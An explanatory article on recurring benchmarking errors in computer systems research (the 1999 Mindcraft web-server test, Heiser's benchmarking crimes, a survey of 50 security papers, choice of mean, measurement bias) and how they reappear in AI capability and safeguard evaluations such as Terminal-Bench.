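# Benchmarking errors from computer systems research that recur in AI capability evaluations

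## What a performance comparison consists of and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare computer systems. Engineers have benchmarked processors, operating systems and databases for decades. AI developers now benchmark their models, partly to find out what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. Systems researchers learned early that a benchmark can run correctly and still lead to a false conclusion. In *Benchmarking Blunders and Things That Go Bump in the Night*, the performance analyst Neil Gunther calls this "right test, wrong conclusion" and considers it ubiquitous. Many of the mistakes that systems researchers documented now turn up in evaluations of AI models.

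### Two web servers on one machine

In April 1999 the test lab Mindcraft compared two ways of running a web server, in a test paid for by Microsoft. One was Windows NT Server with Microsoft's own web server, IIS, and the other was the free operating system Linux with the web server Apache. Mindcraft ran both on the same Dell machine, had a bank of other computers request pages, and counted the answers. Mindcraft's *A File and Web Server Comparison* (1999) reported that Windows peaked at 3,771 requests a second and Linux at 1,000, and that Windows was 3.7 times faster.

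The system under test, the one whose performance is being claimed, was Windows with IIS. The comparator, the rival run alongside it, was Linux with Apache. The baseline is the reference result used to calculate a gain or loss. Here it was the comparator's 1,000 requests per second, but in other comparisons it is the same system's result before a change. The tasks were page requests from WebBench, a standard test program. The setup was everything else that could affect the result: hardware, software versions, settings and the number of requesting machines. The metric was peak requests per second. The last part is the report, and most readers see the other parts only through it.

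In a single series of runs, the choice of metric alone made a large difference to Windows's measured lead over Linux. At 160 request threads, where Linux peaked, Windows was 2.4 times as fast. Comparing each system's peak gave a ratio of 3.8, because Windows was still speeding up at 288 threads. By 224 threads, Linux had collapsed to 68 requests a second, so a comparison at that load would have produced a far bigger ratio.

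Linux users mostly attacked the test setup. Linux Weekly News' *A look at the Mindcraft report* (1999) pointed out that Mindcraft had adjusted the network settings under Windows but not under Linux. Mindcraft had also chosen a version of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) with known networking faults when a newer one was available. Apache apparently wrote a log entry for every request during the test, while IIS delayed its logging until the end. Mindcraft said that it had tuned both sides from the available documentation, and that it had asked for help in Linux newsgroups but received nothing useful. According to Salon's *Microsoft's flawed Linux vs. NT shootout* (1999), Linux users were angrier about how Mindcraft had asked for help than about the results.

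PC Week magazine then hosted a rematch in which engineers from the Linux company Red Hat tuned the Linux side. Baltazar and Chowdhry (1999) published the results in *PC Week Labs' tests show what path Linux must take*.

| Test | Processors | Windows, requests per second | Linux, requests per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindcraft, April 1999 | 4 | 3,771 | 1,000 | 3.8 |
| PC Week, June 1999 | 4 | 4,166 | 1,842 | 2.3 |
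| PC Week, June 1999 | 1 | 1,863 | 1,314 | 1.4 |

Windows won every time, so Mindcraft was right about the winner. The critics were also wrong about some of the causes. They had blamed Apache, but a commercial web server peaked at almost the same level on Linux, and a Red Hat programmer helped trace the problem to the kernel's networking code. However, the later tests did not reproduce the size of the lead. Mindcraft's president, Bruce Weiner (1999), claimed vindication in *Open Benchmark* because Red Hat's experts had beaten Mindcraft's own Linux result by only 14%. But that result came from a June run with a newer kernel, after Mindcraft had taken tuning advice from leading Linux developers for an intermediate test. Measured from the April figure, Linux gained 84%, though Baltazar and Chowdhry cautioned that some of that may come from differences between the two test labs.

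The comparison in the last row of the table is fair to both systems, but the lead still falls to 1.4 because the machine has one processor instead of four. Someone shopping for a small server would have learned very little from "3.7 times faster".

### How researchers came to list their errors

An early dispute was about how to average benchmark results. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned against taking the ordinary average of normalised results, which are results divided by those of a reference machine. A later article gives an example in which Computer 1 takes 1 second to run one program and 1,000 seconds to run another, while Computer 2 takes 10 and 100 seconds. If Computer 1 is the reference, Computer 2's normalised times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so Computer 2 looks about five times slower. If Computer 2 is the reference, Computer 1's normalised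 times are 0.1 and 10, so Computer 1 looks about five times slower.

Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* results. Here that gives √(10 × 0.1) = 1 whichever machine is the reference, so the contradiction disappears. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Computer 1 takes 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and Computer 2 takes 110, yet the geometric mean rates them equal. Smith recommended adding up the times first, weighted by how much each program matters to the user, and normalising afterwards if at all. That seems right when the weights are known, but often they are not, and the geometric mean is still commonly recommended.

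*Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991) describes ways to make a performance comparison misleading. David Bailey worked at NASA's Ames Research Center when parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors, were competing with conventional supercomputers such as the Cray. He wrote the article as mock advice to colleagues with disappointing results. He suggested that they compare their program with untuned Cray code, or with an old program on an obsolete machine, and that they time their own runs on a reserved machine and the rival's on a busy one. Some readers took this as an attack on computer vendors, but Bailey said in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (2009) that he had mainly meant scientists and engineers presenting their own work.

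In his blog post *Benchmarks* (2009), Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney, criticized a competitor, VirtualLogix, for how it had compared its product with OKL4, a small operating-system kernel from his company. VirtualLogix had run OKL4 on a type of processor for which nobody had seriously tuned it, and had published only ratios. By Heiser's account, the two products also did different jobs, since VirtualLogix let the guest operating system run with full hardware privileges and OKL4 did not. Heiser had a commercial stake in the dispute, but his point about ratios doesn't depend on trusting him, because a reader who sees only a ratio can't tell whether either of the numbers behind it is plausible.

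The next year he put up a web page of "benchmarking crimes", which he has kept extending. He doesn't allege intent; incompetence is just as likely, he writes. Van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues, in *SoK*, later reworked the page into a list of 22 "flaws" for a survey of security papers, and Heiser rearranged his own page to match. The current version, by Heiser, in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, has five groups:

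1. Selective benchmarking means testing only where the system does well, as when a graph of database throughput stops at one client per processor core, just before the curve turns bad.
2. Improper handling of results means drawing a wrong figure from sound measurements, such as calling a 10% drop in throughput a "10% overhead" when processor load also rose from 60% to 100%, so that each unit of work really costs 85% more.
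3. Using the wrong benchmarks means choosing tasks that could not show the effect in question, as when someone tests new networking code with a program that mostly does calculations.
4. Improper comparison covers missing or unsuitable baselines, badly configured rivals, and gains that authors count from their own last paper or from a record that someone has since broken.
5. Missing information means leaving out the hardware, the software versions, the scores on individual tests or the absolute numbers behind a ratio.

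Under the first group, Heiser also gives two criteria for any technique that is supposed to improve performance. The progressive criterion is that performance improves significantly in the area of interest, and the conservative criterion is that it does not degrade significantly elsewhere. Authors need to show both, because a technique that speeds one thing up nearly always adds work somewhere, such as bookkeeping. For example, a web server that keeps popular pages in memory will deliver those pages faster, but whether it is a better server also depends on how much memory that takes and whether it delivers the other pages more slowly.

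*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (Heiser, 2025) criticizes a table that ranks operating systems by how many lines of mathematical proof they needed per line of code. The kernel seL4 needed 20 and a newer system 7.5, but this ratio doesn't measure efficiency because it ignores the size of the specification, the precise statement of what the code should do. The proof has to cover the specification, and seL4's is 4,900 lines long, while the newer system's is 2,300. Earlier research found that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement to be proved, so doubling the specification quadruples the proof even if the code stays the same. Heiser adds that the research covered only handwritten proofs, while the newer system relies on automated ones, so correcting the ratio this way gives only a rough comparison.

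*Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) is a similar list for machine learning. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on AI agents in computer security, urged researchers to treat benchmarks for such agents as sceptically as any other system that comes with security claims.

### The same parts in tests of AI models

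A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, often to help decide whether to release it. Many evaluations now give the model a task, such as fixing a faulty program. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators run it with software called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. The harness gives the model the task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, and repeats this until the model finishes or uses up its resource budget (time, computing and text). The harness is therefore part of the setup, as the network settings were in 1999, even when a results table lists only the model's name.

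Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, better tools, a larger budget or further training. It corresponds to tuning in computer systems research. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The claim that elicitation nearly doubled the score uses the same model on the same tasks, with less elicitation, as its baseline. If the model version or the task set had also changed, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from elicitation.

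As a statement about ability, "This model can fix a third of these bugs" implicitly compares the measured score with the score the evaluators would have obtained by trying harder, which is usually unknown. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges this by presenting its results as a "conservative lower bound". Its experiments gave models larger budgets and repeated attempts, but used a single harness and no more elaborate search methods.

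How much elicitation matters in general is unsettled. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found elicitation changed results on certain tasks much more than a change of model version did. However, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* hypothesises that this effect shrinks as models become more capable. It also cites Gringras (2026), who found that the harness had little effect on six leading models' safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

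A mitigation is a measure meant to reduce harm from a model, such as safety training or a filter that screens requests. Suppose a developer adds a filter and reports that 4% of harmful test requests still obtain a harmful answer. To judge the filter, a reader also needs to know this percentage, called the attack success rate, without the filter. A drop from 40% would mean that the filter stops nine in ten of the requests that used to succeed. If the rate was already 5%, the filter does almost nothing, and the low rate is mostly due to the model's existing safety training.

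For defences in ordinary computer systems, van der Kouwe and colleagues say that the proper baseline is usually the original system in its default settings, with no defences on. An AI model's safety training is built in, so if the claim is about the filter, the baseline has to be the model as the developer would otherwise release it. Using a version without safety training would make the filter look much more effective than it is. Heiser's conservative criterion also applies. A filter that refused every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so the developer must also report how many harmless requests the filter refuses.

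### Which way the error points

Benchmarking errors in systems research mostly favour the new method, because a weak comparator makes it look better and the people who run the comparator are normally the people who invented the method. Van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues surveyed security papers in *Benchmarking Flaws Undermine Security Research* and judged that a wrong baseline was always likely to understate a defence's overhead or overstate its effectiveness. Readers can allow for this bias by treating a claimed speed-up as roughly the most they should expect and discounting it somewhat.

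The same habit of lowering a reported score in one's head misleads readers when the test measures dangerous capabilities. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into computer networks, but they give it a clumsy harness and a small budget, and it fails most of the tasks. A low score is the welcome result here, and the careless setup has made the model look safer than it is. A reader who lowers the score moves further from the truth, because the model can do at least what it did in the test, and possibly a good deal more.

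The incentives to find the mistake differ too. Red Hat had a strong reason to prove that Linux could run faster than Mindcraft had measured, and it sent engineers to do so. A developer about to release a model has much less reason to spend another month raising its score on a hacking test. When the same developer advertises the model's coding ability, it has the usual incentive to elicit its own model thoroughly and the competitor's hardly at all.

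## Fifty computer security papers checked for benchmarking flaws

Heiser's list describes benchmarking mistakes but includes little about how often they occur. His only estimate is that about 10% of the papers he reviews mistakenly present lost throughput as overhead. In 2019, van der Kouwe and colleagues, including Heiser, published a study that checked 50 papers on defences against software attacks for 22 flaws. Of the 43 papers where the throughput mistake was possible, 16 contained it, and 2 more described their tests too vaguely to tell.

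### Why security defences resemble AI safeguards

The defences in the study protect programs while they run. Sandboxing, for example, confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can do little damage elsewhere. Such protection nearly always slows the program down. Researchers have long known how to rule out memory errors, which attackers often exploit, so much of the problem would already be solved if speed didn't matter. Most new work therefore gives up some protection to make a defence fast enough to use, and a paper that understates the slowdown overstates its main contribution. Authors also feel pressure to keep the slowdown below fairly arbitrary limits, such as 5%.

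AI mitigations involve the same tradeoff. Their main drawback is that they refuse harmless requests and block useful work, which can lower scores on evaluations that aren't meant to test them. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and scored them by the average share of running time saved. The provider's safety classifiers, which screen for cybersecurity and biology content, stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the tasks. It scored 59.4% when those three counted as failures and 65.6% on the other 29. Nobody knows how the model would have done on the three, but because they are only 3 of 32 tasks, the classifiers can't have lowered its score by more than 9.4 percentage points.

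The resemblance isn't perfect. Anyone can time a slowdown, whereas someone has to judge which of the refused requests were harmless.

### How two readers judged the papers

Van der Kouwe and colleagues took every eligible paper from four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, Security & Privacy, CCS and NDSS) in 2010 and 2015, which gave them 16 and 34 papers respectively. A paper was eligible if its defence was for everyday use rather than offline analysis, was likely to affect speed, and worked by modifying existing software. The last condition gives every paper an obvious baseline, the same software without the defence.

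Two readers independently marked each paper on each flaw as correct, flawed, underspecified or not applicable. "Underspecified" meant that the paper left out information needed to decide. Like conference reviewers, they used only the published text and did not ask the authors for explanations. They disagreed about 8 of the 50 papers and resolved the disagreements by discussion. One reader had missed a flaw in two of these papers, and in the other six both had found the flaw but disagreed about its extent.

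### How common the flaws were

The readers made 851 judgements, excluding cases where a flaw could not apply. They found the paper flawed or underspecified in 256 of these (30%), and the rate was 30% in each year. (The published table gives 162 flawed cases for 2015, but its rows add up to 164, which fits the total of 256.) The papers averaged five flaws each, and only one had none. Because most papers were close to the average, the authors attribute the flaws to habits across the field rather than to a few careless people. They found no evidence of deliberate cheating.

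The table below combines the two years.

| Flaw | Papers it could apply to | Flawed or underspecified | Share | Rated high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data used to adjust the system and to test it | 5 | 4 | 80% | no |
| No indication of variation | 50 | 40 | 80% | no |
| Part of a benchmark suite left out without justification | 42 | 29 | 69% | no |
| Wrong kind of average | 29 | 14 | 48% | no |
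| Only running time measured, not memory or other costs | 50 | 23 | 46% | no |
| Drop in throughput reported as overhead | 43 | 18 | 42% | yes |
| Competitors tested unfairly | 15 | 6 | 40% | yes |
| Likely slowdowns not tested | 50 | 17 | 34% | yes |
| No proper baseline | 50 | 17 | 34% | yes |
| False alarms or missed attacks not tested | 19 | 6 | 32% | no |
| Tests of single operations presented as overall performance | 24 | 6 | 25% | no |
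| Software versions missing | 50 | 12 | 24% | no |
| Bad arithmetic | 50 | 11 | 22% | no |
| Hardware description missing | 50 | 11 | 22% | no |
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 50 | 10 | 20% | yes |
| Scores on individual programs missing | 38 | 7 | 18% | yes |
| Range of settings too narrow | 48 | 8 | 17% | no |
| Parts of the defence not tested separately | 25 | 4 | 16% | no |
| Comparison only with the authors' own earlier work | 15 | 2 | 13% | no |
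| Claimed contributions not tested | 50 | 6 | 12% | yes |
| Simplified or simulated system tested | 50 | 5 | 10% | yes |
| Only ratios between overheads given | 48 | 0 | 0% | no |

The top row is based on five papers. One was clearly flawed, and three were too vague to judge. The authors expected this flaw to matter more as machine learning spread.

Leaving out part of a suite distorts the results because a defence slows some programs much more than others. Eighteen of the papers used SPEC CPU, a standard collection of programs for testing processors, and the highest overhead on any program was often at least ten times the lowest. A few programs were especially slow under many defences. If a paper drops those programs, its average overhead falls, and comparing it with another paper's average for the full suite is misleading. Four papers dropped SPEC programs without mentioning it. The readers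 who checked the papers were lenient when there was a reason for the omission, such as a prototype that could not handle Fortran programs.

### Which flaws did the most damage

The authors classed eight flaws as high-impact, meaning that each was almost always a major threat to the usefulness of an evaluation. They thought reviewers should demand a revision whenever they found one of these flaws.

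The errors usually favour the new system. All the inappropriate benchmarks in the sample made the overhead look too low or the protection too strong, and every unfair comparison with a competitor made the new defence look better than it was. Two papers reported a much higher overhead for a competitor than its own authors had published, without explaining the difference. Another quoted a competitor's unoptimised result although an optimised one was available.

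Twelve papers had no proper baseline. Five gave none, and five ran theirs in an unusual configuration. For instance, if the baseline already runs inside a slow framework that the defence needs, the comparison leaves out the slowdown the framework causes. One paper's baseline was easier to attack than a standard system, which is like testing a filter on a model without safety training.

Some flaws received the rating because they can hinder later research. If a paper claims an unrealistically low overhead, the next group has to beat a figure that the paper's defence never achieved. Someone who gets an idea to work may also have trouble publishing it if an earlier paper claimed the same contribution without testing it. The case for giving the rating to missing individual scores is weaker. The authors admit that the effect is hard to estimate, and argue mainly that an overall score can hide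 outliers or an incomplete suite.

Two of the most common flaws are not on the high-impact list. Using only part of a benchmark suite did not always seem to introduce bias, and the authors expected that failing to report variation would do little harm in well-run experiments. The expectation about variation seems reasonable for programs whose running time barely changes between runs, but not for AI agents, whose scores vary much more.

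### Overhead arithmetic

Suppose one defence adds 6% to a program's running time and a new version adds 13%. Authors sometimes call this a 7% increase. The overhead rose by 7 percentage points, but it is now about 2.17 times what it was (13/6). Heiser concludes that such a system is less than half as good as the original. That goes too far for a user who cares only about waiting time, because a program that takes 100 seconds without either defence would take 113 seconds instead of 106, or 6.6% longer. If a filter goes from refusing 6% of harmless requests to refusing 13%, the doubling is the more useful description, because the filter turns away more than twice as many people.

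Dividing by the wrong number can understate a slowdown far more. Heiser cites a conference paper that reported an 82.89% slowdown for an operation whose time had risen from 0.39 to 2.28 microseconds. Its authors had divided the added time by the new time: (2.28 − 0.39)/2.28 = 0.829. Dividing by the original time gives a slowdown of 485%. Dividing by the new time always gives a figure below 100%, however bad the slowdown is. The reviewers missed the mistake, but the authors later issued a correction.

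The throughput mistake is harder to spot because every reported number may be accurate. In Heiser's example, throughput fell by 10% while processor load rose from 60% to 100%. The 85% figure is the increase in processor load per unit of data, calculated by dividing load by throughput. With the original throughput set to 1, the result was 0.60/1.00 = 0.60 before the change and 1.00/0.90 = 1.11 after it, and 1.11/0.60 = 1.85, an increase of 85%.

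Throughput fell by only 10% because the original system left the processor idle 40% of the time, and the extra work used up that idle time first. On a server that is only 10% busy, a defence could multiply the processing for each request several times without reducing throughput. The extra work would still take processor time that other programs could have used. Authors can avoid the mistake by keeping the processor fully loaded in both tests, or by reporting its load next to the throughput.

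A generous resource budget can hide the overhead of an AI mitigation in the same way. Suppose a monitoring system makes an agent use its whole allowance of output tokens (the units of text a model produces) instead of 60%, and the agent's score drops by 10% because it completes fewer tasks. The agent then uses 85% more tokens per completed task.

### Averaging speed ratios

*How not to lie with statistics* warned that the arithmetic mean of speed ratios can favour either system, depending on which one is the baseline. Suppose system B runs one program twice as fast as system A and another at half A's speed. The ratios are 2 and 0.5 whichever system is the baseline, so their arithmetic mean is 1.25 and the system being compared with the baseline looks 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which favours neither system.

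Van der Kouwe and colleagues therefore treated the geometric mean as the only correct average for overhead ratios. They were able to recompute the average for eight papers that should have used it. The arithmetic and geometric means differed by under 1% in four papers and by between 2% and 16% in three, and in the worst case the arithmetic mean was more than twice the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never lower than their geometric mean, so the error made the researchers' own defences appear to have higher overhead, which suggests ignorance rather than spin.

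Allowing only the geometric mean is too strict, though, because Smith's objection that it doesn't track total time still holds. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, settles much of the dispute by asking which improvements should count equally. If a 10% improvement matters as much on a short program as on a long one, as it usually does in a benchmark suite, the geometric mean is the right choice. For example, one SPEC program takes 503 seconds and another takes 113 on the same machine, but the longer one isn't 4.5 times as important.

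If the programs will be run one after another, total time matters, and a second saved on any of them counts equally. The right average for speeds is then the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. If system B runs one program at 2 times system A's speed and another at 0.5 times, the harmonic mean is 0.8. That is correct if each program takes an hour on A, because A then needs two hours for both and B needs two and a half. Lieven Eeckhout argued in 2024 that computer architects should abandon the geometric mean for the harmonic mean, and Nematallah replies that this implicitly assumes the programs run back to back. If the programs differ in length, the harmonic mean has to be weighted to account for that.

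Researchers who test how well AI agents speed up programs now have the same disagreement about which mean to use. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean to compare program fixes from different sources, because none of them is the natural baseline. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark of software optimisation tasks, uses the harmonic mean. If one program becomes 1,000 times faster and another slows to a tenth of its speed, the geometric mean shows a tenfold speedup, while the harmonic mean shows about a fivefold slowdown. But a few failures can largely determine the harmonic mean. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that on the SWE-fficiency benchmark, the ten worst tasks supplied between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines an agent's score.

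The choice of summary measure can also change which model ranks first. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the average share of running time saved, by 67.4% to 59.4%, but Opus was ahead on the geometric mean of the speed-ups, by 3.94 to 3.83. The share of time saved can't exceed 100%, so making a program 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster raises its score only from 90% to 99%. The geometric mean counts the same improvement as a tenfold gain, so it favors an agent with a few very large speed-ups.

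### Limits of the count

The 2019 study counted flaws but mostly could not measure how much they had changed the results, with averaging mistakes the main exception. For the throughput mistake, the study reports with confidence that the true overhead was higher than stated, but the papers it checked lacked the data to show by how much.

Fifty papers is also a small sample, and some of the percentages are based on far fewer. Only a very large change between 2010 and 2015 could have stood out, such as the fall in the share of papers that failed to test a claimed contribution, from 6 of 16 to none of 34. Published papers may also have better or worse evaluations than submitted ones, because reviewers may reject the worst evaluations or favour flattering ones. To avoid shaming anyone, the authors did not reveal which papers had which flaws, so an outsider who doubts a judgement has to repeat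 the work.

The study's most important limit for AI is that it is mainly about speed. The authors considered protection just as important, but much harder to benchmark without bias. They did find that four papers from 2010 never tested whether the defence made programs more secure, and that five papers chose the known vulnerabilities for their tests without any systematic method. But the 30% figure mostly describes how researchers measured the slowdown from their defences, not how often they exaggerated the protection.

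### A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

A larger survey in AI research, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), had a different focus. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading AI conferences. They looked at construct validity, which means whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, exam questions for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model that answers them well may still struggle with larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 27.0% used at least some tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain.

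The clearest overlap with the security study is in statistics. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other 84% did not, which is close to the 80% of security papers that gave no clear indication of variation. The criteria were not identical, since the security study's readers accepted even a general statement that all standard deviations were below 1%.

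The review did not cover most of what can go wrong when someone uses a benchmark to compare models. None of its questions concern the harness, the resource budget or whether the evaluators tuned each model equally well. The closest to elicitation is a question about few-shot prompting, in which the model sees some worked examples before it answers. A developer could therefore use a benchmark that follows all the review's recommendations and still compare a carefully elicited model with a poorly elicited one.

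Its judgements are also less consistent. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, who gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined the ability it tested, they agreed 53.7% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin, so the finding that 78.2% of papers gave a definition is weak evidence. The published agreement figures don't cover the question about statistics, so the reliability of the 16.0% figure is unknown.

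The closest AI counterpart to the fifty security papers would be a set of papers and company reports that claim a model is capable or a safeguard works. Bean and colleagues instead looked at the papers that introduced the tests, and acknowledge that their sample excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review.

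## Test setups that decided the result: a compiler comparison and Terminal-Bench

Two evaluators can use the same benchmark, the same baseline and correct arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, because a detail of the test setup favors one of the options being compared. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) call this measurement bias, a term from the natural and social sciences, in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* They tested a routine question, whether one compiler setting makes programs faster than another, and got both answers by changing setup details that none of the papers they surveyed had mentioned.

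### One compiler setting, both faster and slower

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. The compiler gcc offers several levels of optimisation, and level O3 adds optimisations for speed to those in O2. Mytkowicz and colleagues compiled each program at both levels and divided the O2 running time by the O3 running time, so a result above 1 means that O3 was faster.

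They ran the 12 C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a version of the standard processor suite, on two Intel processors, the Pentium 4 and the Core 2. They repeated some of the tests on a simulated processor. They took the usual precautions, such as keeping the machines almost free of other work and repeating every measurement. Then they varied two things unrelated to either optimisation level.

One was link order. The compiler turns each of a program's source files into a separate piece of machine code, and a tool called the linker joins the pieces in the order in which someone lists them. The order does not affect what the program computes, but it changes where the instructions sit in memory. Processors fetch instructions in fixed-size blocks, so a short loop that repeats millions of times may fit inside one block with one link order and straddle two with another. On the simulator, the researchers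 could see how this affected the compression program bzip2. When its busiest loop fit in a single block, the simulated processor ran faster because it stored the loop instead of fetching it repeatedly. The Core 2 has a similar feature, but Intel had not published enough detail for the researchers to confirm that it was the cause there too.

The other was the size of the environment variables, text settings such as the user's name and home folder that a Unix system copies into the memory of every program it starts. They sit in front of the stack, the area where a program keeps its local variables. Adding a few bytes to the settings changes the address where the stack starts, even if the program never reads them. At some addresses, the processor probably treats a read as if it depended on an unfinished write, and delays it. One program had ten times as many delayed reads at its slowest environment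 size as at its fastest. For a tiny program that only adds to three counters, extra bytes in an unused variable often changed the running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%. Two researchers whose usernames differ in length could therefore get different results on the same machine.

Mytkowicz and colleagues built perlbench, a program based on the Perl interpreter, with 33 link orders: the default, the alphabetical one and 31 random ones. O3 looked 7% slower than O2 with the least favourable order and 8% faster with the most favourable. (Another passage in the paper gives a slightly wider range.) They ran each version five times and got nearly the same figure every time. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because repetition only shows the variation within one setup, and this error stays the same until someone changes the setup.

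Perlbench was unusually sensitive. The median gap between a program's best and worst link order was 2 percentage points on the Core 2 and 8 on the Pentium 4. Still, link order determined whether O3 looked like a gain or a loss for 5 of the 12 programs on the Core 2, and environment size did so for 4. The researchers expected Intel's own compiler to be less sensitive, since Intel knows what runs well on its processors, but with that compiler link order determined the result for 10 programs and environment size for 6. They also found no simple rule for avoiding the bias. The best link order for one processor was not the best for the other, and O3 looked alternately better and worse as the environment grew.

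They then surveyed 133 recent papers from four leading conferences. Of the 88 that had a section on experiments, none dealt with measurement bias adequately. The papers reported a median speed-up of 10%. Bias could account for most of a gain that size on the Pentium 4, where a typical program had an 8-point range, but not on the Core 2, where the range was 2 points. Nearly all the papers used more than one benchmark, which helps only if the biases of different programs cancel out. When the researchers averaged the speed-ups of all 12 of their programs in each of 66 memory layouts, the average still varied by 7%.

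### Randomising the setup and testing the cause

The first remedy is to run the comparison in many setups and average the results. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes to get 484 setups, and ran perlbench three times per setup at each optimisation level. The mean ratio was 1.007 ± 0.003, so O3 makes perlbench about 0.7% faster, far less than the 7% loss or 8% gain that a single setup could have produced.

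Randomising removes bias only from the factors that somebody has thought to vary. It can also make experiments harder to repeat. Some versions of Linux already start the stack at a random address as a security measure, and the researchers switched this off for that reason. If they had left it on, some of the hidden bias would have appeared as variation between runs, which is less convenient but shows the uncertainty in the results more accurately.

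The second remedy, causal analysis, tests an explanation by interfering with the supposed cause. The researchers believed that environment size affected the O3 result by moving the stack, so they forced the stack to start at the same address every time and varied the environment size again. The result no longer changed for 11 of the 12 programs, which supports the explanation. It still changed for perlbench, which they found also copies the environment variables into a second area of memory. Fixing the position of that area too removed most of the remaining effect. Causal analysis can show that a plausible explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't give an unbiased measurement, which randomising can.

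### Defective tasks in Terminal-Bench

For AI agents, the setup includes the installed software, the memory and time allowed, and the program that grades the result. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this setup for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. Each task has written instructions, a prepared machine, time and memory limits, a reference solution known to work, and tests that grade the end result.

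Although people and language models had reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat the tests before release, users filed more than 50 defect reports within months. Buchanan, who also led the repair release for the Terminal-Bench team, and her colleagues collected these reports and records of earlier attempts, had AI agents look for faults, and left the final decisions to human maintainers. They concluded that 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) needed repair. The human check was necessary because, measured against the final list, the AI reviewers' precision and recall correspond to finding 20 of the 28 defective tasks and raising 15 false alarms.

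The defects were of three types, and some tasks had more than one:

- In 16 tasks the instructions and the tests disagreed, so the tests could reject a solution that did everything the instructions asked.
- In 12 tasks something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release.
- In 8 tasks the machine or its limits were inadequate, so a correct solution could run out of memory or time.

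The query-optimize task belongs to the first group. Its tests required the agent to leave the database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this. An agent that sped up the query by reorganising the file would have failed without breaking any stated rule. The release note from Terminal-Bench (2026) describes a different fault in the same task, which may have had both. The instructions asked for PostgreSQL, but the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect.

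The published pass rates, averaged over the agents in the re-test, show that the size of the damage varied enormously.

| Task | Type of defect | Pass rate before repair | Pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Instructions and tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions and tests; machine limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Instructions and tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
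| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions and tests; machine limits | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| query-optimize | Instructions and tests; machine limits | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Outside change | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five tasks account for 63% of all the change in pass rates. These five alone raise an average agent's score across the 89 tasks by about 3.4 percentage points. The tests had often rejected agents' correct solutions to these tasks.

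After the repairs, the pass rate fell on 10 of the 28 tasks, though several of the drops are small enough to be run-to-run variation. The biggest drop was on overfull-hbox, where a faulty build had left the tests with nothing to compare the answer against, so they had accepted wrong answers.

People who agree that a task is defective may still disagree about how to fix it. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai had already published a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with changes to the instructions of 11 tasks. When instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer. Z.ai also repaired the machines, for example by installing a small software package whose absence had crashed Claude Code,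 Anthropic's harness. Z.ai reported that its machine repairs alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%. Some of the failures behind the earlier score were crashes, which readers would have had no reason to suspect from the score.

### Scores and ranks after the repairs

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on both the original benchmark and the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most and rose three places in the ranking, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version. The repairs probably helped weak agents less because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and repairing a hard task does little for an agent that would fail it anyway. Although every agent had faced the same faulty tasks, the faults had lowered the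 strong agents' scores more.

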